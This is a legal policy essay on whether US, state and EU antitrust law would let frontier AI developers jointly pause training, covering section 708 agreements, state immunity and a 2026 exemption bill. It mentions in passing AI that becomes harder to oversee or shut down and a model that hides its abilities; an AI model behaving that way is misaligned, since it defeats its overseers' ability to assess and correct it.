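The contract would have to be precise, because each company bears the burden of proving that its actions fell within the approved agreement. Alaga and Schuett propose that developers pause "similar" models, but they leave open whether similarity depends on size, design, training data or computing power. A developer that paused a model could lose its defence for that decision if a court later found that the model was not similar. A limit based on size is cruder, but compliance with it is much easier to prove.

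The developers would also have to get approval long before they needed it. An agency that has no rules for voluntary agreements must write some, as the Energy Department did before its nuclear consortium. The waiting periods in the U.S. Code are at least 30 days for public comment, 30 days between publication of the rules and the date they take effect, and seven days' notice of the first drafting meeting:

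30 + 30 + 7 = 67 days.

The agency can skip the comment period in an emergency, but the companies must still draft the agreement and wait for the Attorney General's finding, so a pause designed after a failed test would come too late. If the government had already approved an agreement that specified the test and the 60-day pause, the developers could stop on the day a model failed.

Once the pause began, officials would have to supervise it actively. They would need to understand the test results, check that training had stopped and decide for themselves when it could resume. If a private auditor made those decisions and officials only received the minutes, a plaintiff could argue that nobody in government was supervising.

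Alaga and Schuett worry that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors. A plaintiff who proved this had happened could probably defeat the defence, which does not cover deliberate violations of antitrust law. Using government testers would make this kind of deception much harder.

Finally, the contract would be less binding than it looks. If the government ended the agreement early, the companies would have to stop enforcing their penalties. Even during the contract, a developer might decide that a new model was worth more than the penalty, pay it and continue with the model.

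A narrow pause that a willing administration had prepared in advance would probably qualify for the defence. A broad slowdown probably would not.

### The same pause under state supervision

Suppose the four developers take their contract to California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. A state law signed in September 2025 already requires large frontier AI developers to publish plans for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow those plans, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

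Neither law would protect the contract. For immunity, a state must clearly intend to restrict competition. These laws only require each company to be careful, and they don't mention agreements between developers to limit their work. An office may receive reports about dangerous models, but neither law gives any official the job of approving an agreement among four competitors to pause training.

California's law could still help hold a developer to a pause it chose independently. If a developer's published plan says that it will stop training any model that fails a certain test, the state can penalise it for continuing. Its competitors may read the plan and write similar ones for their own reasons. Each company's commitment would then be to the state rather than to its competitors, which is close to what the FTC asked of the truck makers. The commitment is weak, because a developer can change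 its plan as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. If the companies agreed on the wording in private, a court could still find an agreement between them.

California would need a new statute to protect the 60-day contract itself. It would have to state that developers may jointly stop training after a specified failure. A panel of officials with no stake in the industry would examine the test, hear from customers and developers outside the agreement, and approve, shorten or reject the pause. If the panel actually did this work, the contract would probably satisfy both conditions for state-action immunity. The effect on customers outside California would not necessarily defeat immunity, since most of the raisins in *Parker* were also sold out of state.

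Even then, the state-action doctrine would not by itself prevent Nebraska from suing under its own antitrust law, because the doctrine limits federal antitrust law. A section 708 agreement is better in this respect, because Congress extended the defence to similar state laws.

Federal officials could also challenge the California statute directly. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a judge can block the law and Congress can override it. If either happened during the pause, the developers would be left with a private promise to restrict output, as the truck makers were when California lost its waivers. They could limit their legal exposure by writing the contract to end automatically if the statute is blocked or overridden. But training might then resume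 after a court ruling about federal power, while the model was still unsafe.

State supervision does not need the President's cooperation, so developers would most want to use it if the administration refused a section 708 agreement. But the state route would also be least secure then, because an administration that opposed the pause strongly enough to refuse such an agreement would probably also try to overturn a state law that allowed the pause.

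### How frontier AI differs from the precedents

Only a handful of companies make frontier models, whereas thousands of farmers grew raisins. Having so few companies makes a pause easier to negotiate and check, but more harmful to customers, who have few alternatives. It also makes the agreement depend on every developer, since one that refuses to join may be enough to cause the disaster the others paused to prevent.

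AI models also change faster than officials usually decide. Unlike a solvent, a model may be different after months of business review. Alaga and Schuett note that the version of GPT-4 that outside testers examined in 2023 differed from the one OpenAI released. They also warn that engineers who cannot train large models during a pause might improve their methods on small ones, then make a sudden leap when the pause ends. Developers could prevent that by pausing more kinds of research, but this would restrict competition more broadly and make it harder to show that no milder restriction would work.

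There is no agreed way to measure the danger. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 percent thought developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous abilities, but what counts as sufficient is still an open question, and Alaga and Schuett do not propose a threshold. AI developers have no scale comparable to the energy labels and pollution estimates that the European washing-machine makers had. Some past warnings have also proved excessive. Singh recalls that OpenAI held back GPT-2 as possibly too dangerous, then released it without the large harms it had feared. Without an accepted measure, officials and judges depend heavily on the judgment of the companies that want the agreement.

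Some developers would stay outside any American pause. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought people worried too much that Chinese companies would catch up. They expected pauses to be short, American export controls to keep advanced chips scarce in China, and Chinese companies to have less incentive to build frontier models. The last expectation has not held up, since Chinese companies now publish the best open-weight models, which are only some months behind the leading American models. Open-weight models also cannot be recalled, so if one proves dangerous, people who have downloaded it can keep using it whatever agreement its publisher signs.

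Companies that don't join a pause strengthen the legal case for it, because they give customers an alternative and so reduce the harm to competition. But they also make the pause less effective, and a restriction that does not prevent the danger is hard to call necessary.

Members of a pause may want to put pressure on companies that refuse to join. Alaga and Schuett suggest that cloud providers could enforce pauses by restricting access to computing power. Doing this to a developer that had never agreed to pause would be legally dangerous. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power and also develop AI models. If they agreed to cut off a competitor that would not pause, they would be organising a group boycott using computing power they own. Alaga and Schuett recommend not retaliating against developers that stay out.

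### Authorities abroad

An American safe harbor protects companies only from American antitrust law. As Hua and Belfield explain, EU competition law can reach any foreign company with customers or activities in the EU, and private claims there can far exceed the fine. If the four developers stopped training, European customers would wait for new models too. The European Commission could investigate the contract even if the President had initiated it and the Attorney General had approved it.

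In Europe the developers could at least argue that the safety benefits outweighed the lost competition. They might show that the pause improved the product and that European users shared the benefit, but they would have more difficulty showing that it left enough competition. The washing-machine makers passed that test because they still competed on price and performance. AI developers could also still compete on price, but they would have agreed to pause their main form of competition, which is building more capable models. A 60-day limit would help their case. An indefinite pause by all the leading companies would be very hard to defend.

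### A legal duty to stop

A law that orders developers to stop avoids most of these difficulties, since they can obey it without any agreement. It would also bind a developer that refused to sign a contract, and a company could not escape it by paying its competitors a penalty.

The EU already has part of such a system. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test for serious risks and reduce them. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. If it gave four companies that order on the same day, each could comply without talking to the others.

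California and New York have not gone as far. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with the governor, the ban was removed, but developers must still publish safety plans and report incidents.

Alaga and Schuett think the law should eventually require pauses, but they expect several problems. Legislation is slow, developers may lobby for weak rules, and a regulator may choose not to enforce them. Lawmakers would also have to define a frontier model and a dangerous ability, which is no easier for them than for the companies. An American statute could keep a foreign model off the American market, but it could not stop a company from training one in China.

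Developers would also have to limit their joint action to what the law required. If a regulator ordered a 60-day halt and the four companies agreed among themselves to extend it to 90 days, they could cite a legal duty only for the first 60.

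## Should Congress write a new exemption, and what should it contain?

No federal law yet requires AI developers to stop work on a dangerous model, and the existing safe harbors give little protection to rivals that agree to stop together. Several lawyers and members of Congress want a new exemption to protect such agreements.

Felstead would build on existing statutes. The joint research Act now excludes agreements to limit output, and he proposes amending it to cover limits "demonstrably linked to risk mitigation". A newly discovered vulnerability or dangerous ability could trigger such a limit. The process would have to be transparent, time-limited and open to review.

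That amendment might help less than developers hope. The joint research Act guarantees them the rule of reason, under which courts weigh only effects on competition. Unless Congress also told judges to weigh safety, developers could still lose, though they would owe less. If the AI subscribers proved a loss of $120 million, a valid notice under the Act would reduce the damages from $360 million to $120 million.

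Felstead's other option for Congress is to write an exemption like the one in the 2015 cybersecurity Act, either by amending that Act or by passing a separate law. If Congress does nothing, he suggests, the agencies could restore the guidelines they withdrew in 2024 and add explicit safe harbors for AI safety research. The Justice Department could also encourage developers to ask for review letters.

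### The bill before Congress

Members of Congress took the 2015 Act as their model. In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed an AI exemption for the annual defence bill in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Senators also turned to the defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that they had secured a narrow exemption in it earlier in the year. By September, however, Gold described the exemption as something they had "sought", which suggests that they lost it in later negotiations.

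On July 23 Latta introduced a separate bill with George Whitesides, a California Democrat. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in the Senate. By late August the House had only referred it to the Judiciary Committee, according to FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), and neither chamber appears to have voted on it since. The bill will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

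The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six risks that developers could tackle together:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, copies or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health.
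- AI becomes much harder for its developers or the authorities to oversee or shut down.
- AI improves itself, or helps to improve other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the dangers above.
- Intruders can get into a model, creating one of those dangers or benefiting one of the four countries.

This bill would let companies share information and assistance about these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, use, development or training of AI to reduce the risks, if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. The bill would explicitly allow rivals to withhold a product, which the four narrow exemptions that Congress passed between 1990 and 2015 did not clearly do.

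The four developers want to stop training for 60 days if a model proves able to shut down a power grid. To do this under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, they would need an invitation from the President, a finding that nothing milder would work, and active supervision by officials. Under the bill, they would only need to send a notice describing the risk and the pause before they stop training.

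The companies' customers could still sue. The exemption is a defence, so the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk. The bill allows other purposes only if they account for an insubstantial part of what the companies did. This could lead to long litigation over whether the exemption covers a developer that also expected the pause to save it money. If the defence failed, the companies would owe treble damages, as they would without the exemption.

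Senator Adam Schiff's office has presented the bill mainly as a defence against China. Its *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) concentrates on distillation, in which a developer cheaply copies the abilities of another developer's model by training its own on that model's answers. But the bill's text covers much more than distillation. A joint limit on using AI to speed up AI research, which Amodei called for in September, could qualify under the risk of self-improvement if the companies showed how self-improvement might lead to one of the other dangers in the bill.

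Senator Adam Schiff's office says in its one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), that price-fixing, dividing markets, boycotts and monopolisation would stay illegal. The bill makes that explicit only for companies that share information. An agreement on prices would still be illegal, because it does not delay or limit AI. It is less clear whether a boycott would be, since rivals that refused to serve a particular customer could say they were limiting the "use" of a dangerous model.

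Latta's June amendment was stricter than the July bill. Companies planning a delay had to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department, and either agency could defeat the exemption by determining that the companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The July bill dropped both terms. If the companies prove their purpose, the Justice Department can stop a delay only by showing that it would probably increase the listed risks overall. A sincere and useful delay could therefore continue far longer than necessary, however much it harmed customers.

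### Does antitrust law really stop safety work?

Supporters argue that company lawyers keep safety researchers from talking to their counterparts at other developers. This is plausible because allowing a call between two engineers may expose the company to treble damages, while forbidding it does no harm that the company can easily measure. Cautious lawyers will therefore forbid some lawful calls.

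The best evidence comes from testimony by Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, quoted in Just Security. He said antitrust law had made the Forum's members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". According to Schiff's office, Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Meserole said distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

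Meserole represents companies that would benefit from an exemption, but he spoke on the record about his own organisation and named a specific conversation that its members had avoided. Little else in the debate is as concrete. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all publicly asked for government action on the issue, but their requests don't show what they would do if the government acted.

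Much of the remaining evidence is anecdote or prediction. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame company lawyers when speaking off the record. It also quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that risk-averse legal teams would be unlikely to allow significant cooperation between ordinary employees. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only each other's public models in 2025 because they feared regulators, but they may equally have wanted to keep their unreleased models secret.

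Nobody appears to have counted the projects that lawyers stopped, or worked out how many would have failed anyway because the companies distrust each other. Just Security's contributors accept that competitive pressure and personal rivalries also limit cooperation, but they consider fear of antitrust law a central obstacle. They openly say they are not neutral, since they developed a similar proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill.

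However, some evidence suggests that companies can cooperate without an exemption. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share information, and in September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind worked together for weeks without one. The subscribers' lawsuit followed almost immediately, so lawyers can now cite a real case when they refuse to approve cooperation. But the subscribers are complaining about a slowdown, so their case gives lawyers much less reason to forbid a warning about fraudulent accounts.

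The argument changes when developers want to withhold a product. Lawyers have good reason to block a joint pause, because a court might well condemn it, and the firm commitments it needs would help to prove the agreement. It is clear without a survey of company lawyers that the law deters such a pause, so the dispute is over whether it should.

Just Security offers two practical reasons for allowing joint delays. First, releasing models only to trusted customers could slow distillation, but if only two of three developers with similar models limit access, a Chinese laboratory can copy the third. Second, an executive order asks developers to give officials 30 days to test a new model before release. A developer that offered 90 days would fall two months behind its rivals unless they agreed to do the same.

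Both examples are more modest than a halt to AI progress, and both involve a benefit that one company cannot produce alone. But the government could require the 90 days itself, and the exemption's critics make the same point about safety rules in general.

### Would an exemption protect the public or the leading companies?

The Trump administration's antitrust officials distrust the companies' motives. Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson thought "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that lobby for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and noted that the President sets AI policy. Law360 reported that in October, after the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators, the administration accused them of "moat-digging", or building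 barriers that keep competitors away from established companies.

This charge is persuasive because of the combination of requests. Costly safety rules can keep newcomers out, and an exemption can let the companies already in the market stop racing one another. With both, the leading developers could relax without losing customers to anyone. An exemption alone would protect them much less. If they slowed down and smaller developers did not have to, the smaller ones would catch up.

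Two Republican senators rejected an exemption on the same day Ferguson spoke. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026) reposted their remarks from Politico. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, accused AI executives of wanting to "lock in our monopoly status" and said a company about to destroy the world should just stop. Josh Hawley of Missouri said "Absolutely not" to letting three or four of the most powerful companies in history collude.

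Cruz is right about the law, since any developer may stop alone, and Anthropic did slow some of its work in November. Supporters of an exemption reply that if one company stops alone, its competitors can still create the danger. That argument is fair when several companies can build the same dangerous model, but it is a weak excuse for a company that keeps building one nobody else can match.

Hawley instead plans legislation that would make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). In October a House Democrat circulated draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Liability could make companies cautious without any agreement between them, just as A stopped selling the cheap paint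 stripper because it feared lawsuits. It works less well for a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it has.

Other critics share the developers' fears about AI but don't want developers to write the rules. In a September 16 letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), twenty organisations including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Senate leaders to let the government set binding safety standards and require independent audits. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

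In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) go further and call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. They would structure safety talks differently until Washington provides better leadership. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but doubts that outside evaluators can restrain a company that controls their access. He points out that supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it. He expects evaluators without that backing to be outmatched or to end up working for the companies they check.

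Supporters of binding rules can also support an exemption. Four signatories of the September letter (the Alliance for Secure AI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute) had endorsed the July bill. An exemption can cover the period before the rules exist, which may be long. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation. But a voluntary pause could make Congress feel less need to act, just as voluntary standards for table saws helped delay a federal rule.

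### Is guidance enough?

Most of the antitrust experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel in November 2026 opposed an exemption, but many of them wanted the agencies to publish guidance. Only one of the seven answers the Chamber quoted came from an expert who was open to an exemption. That expert worried that explicit coordination without an exemption or guidance would lead to a "slippery slope".

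One of the others saw little point in cluttering the law with special exceptions, but admitted that fear of lawsuits may deter useful cooperation. Another thought the real problem was that developers lack the right incentives, and favoured regulation before release. A third feared that Congress would lock in rules that technology soon made obsolete, whereas agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance. The panel is a useful sample of opinion, but seven anonymous answers collected by a business lobby do not show what antitrust lawyers in general believe.

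The agencies can easily withdraw guidance, as they did in 2024, and that is also its main weakness. Even permanent guidance would not bind a subscriber or a state attorney general. One panellist preferred review letters to legislation but wished for more confidence in today's agencies.

The July bill doesn't remove the fear of lawsuits either. A company usually has to prove a defence with evidence, so it could still spend years handing over documents before it won. An exemption would improve a company's chance of winning much more than it would reduce the cost of being sued.

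The agencies should first issue guidance on warnings and joint testing, because most of that work is probably lawful already and they could publish a statement quickly. A narrow exemption for sharing would then add protection from private suits with little harm to competition. Guidance can't make an unlawful agreement lawful, so Congress would have to pass a statute to permit joint delays. Its terms would need to be considerably stricter than those in the July bill.

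### What terms would prevent abuse?

| Term | Failure it guards against | July 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| A list of permitted acts | Safety talks grow into general business planning | Lists risks, but allows almost any kind of delay or limit |
| Prior notice | Officials discover a restriction after it has done its damage | Required for delays, with no waiting period |
| An official in the room | Executives make side deals | Not required |
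| A ban on discussing prices and pay | Rivals use safety meetings to raise prices or hold down salaries | Covers prices and costs, but only when companies share information |
| Access for smaller firms | Large developers keep warnings to themselves or shut out competitors | Protects firms of any size, but does not make large ones admit small ones |
| Public records | Customers cannot find out about a restriction or challenge it | Keeps notices secret |
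| An expiry date | Protection outlasts the danger | None |

A list of permitted acts works best when it describes what companies may do as well as which risks they may discuss. A judge can check the companies' conduct against a provision such as "delay the release of a model that fails a specified test, for up to 60 days," whereas "limit development to reduce the risk of losing control" leaves the companies wide discretion. Precise lists go out of date, as developers found when the 2015 cybersecurity Act didn't cover a model that hides its abilities. Congress could let an agency add new risks after public comment but keep the list of permitted acts short.

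Under the July bill, companies could send a notice in the morning and stop work that afternoon, before anyone had time to read it. A long waiting period would be worse in an emergency, because it would force companies to keep training a model they believed to be dangerous. One compromise would let a pause begin at once but end after two weeks unless an official approved it in writing. The official would have to find, as under section 708, that nothing less restrictive would work. Silence should not count as approval, because that is how the title insurers' rates took effect.

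Section 708 requires a federal employee to attend every meeting. This makes sense when executives discuss how long to withhold a model, but much less when two engineers need to compare notes on an attack at midnight. Congress could require an official for any discussion of delays and let engineers exchange technical warnings without one, provided they kept a record. The official would need enough expertise to notice when participants were using technical arguments to hide commercial ones.

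A ban on discussing prices should cover agreements to delay as well as to share, and it should name pay. Developers compete fiercely for researchers, and Karpf writes that some top engineers attract eight- or nine-figure salaries. Companies that agree to stop training a model may be tempted to stop bidding for one another's staff too. The July bill's ban on exchanging cost information might cover salaries, but naming pay would settle the question without a lawsuit.

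Smaller firms need access to warnings because a warning protects only those who receive it. Just Security notes that the Frontier Model Forum has no startup members, and SpaceXAI does not belong to it either. If large developers learn how to block a distillation campaign and small ones do not, the attackers will move to the small ones. But wider membership makes leaks more likely, which matters when a warning describes an unfixed flaw. Congress could require large developers to admit any firm that meets published security conditions, and let an outsider hear appeals from firms they reject.

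The July bill keeps companies' notices secret because of the same worry about leaks, but it hides more than it needs to. The public could safely learn which companies had agreed to a delay, the general kind of danger they cited, and when the delay would end. The technical details could stay sealed until the companies had fixed the problem. Without that public information, subscribers would see only that new models were arriving more slowly, and the developer's competitors would have no chance to tell officials that a milder measure had worked for them.

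Congress needs to set one expiry date for the exemption and another for each agreement made under it. An exemption that lapses every few months, as the 2015 Act has, will worry the lawyers it was meant to reassure. A five-year term would give companies some certainty and still make Congress review how they had used the exemption. Each agreed pause should last weeks, and anyone who wants to extend it should have to produce new evidence. The pause should also end automatically if the government withdraws its approval, so that developers are not left, as the truck makers were, with an agreement that no public authority supports.
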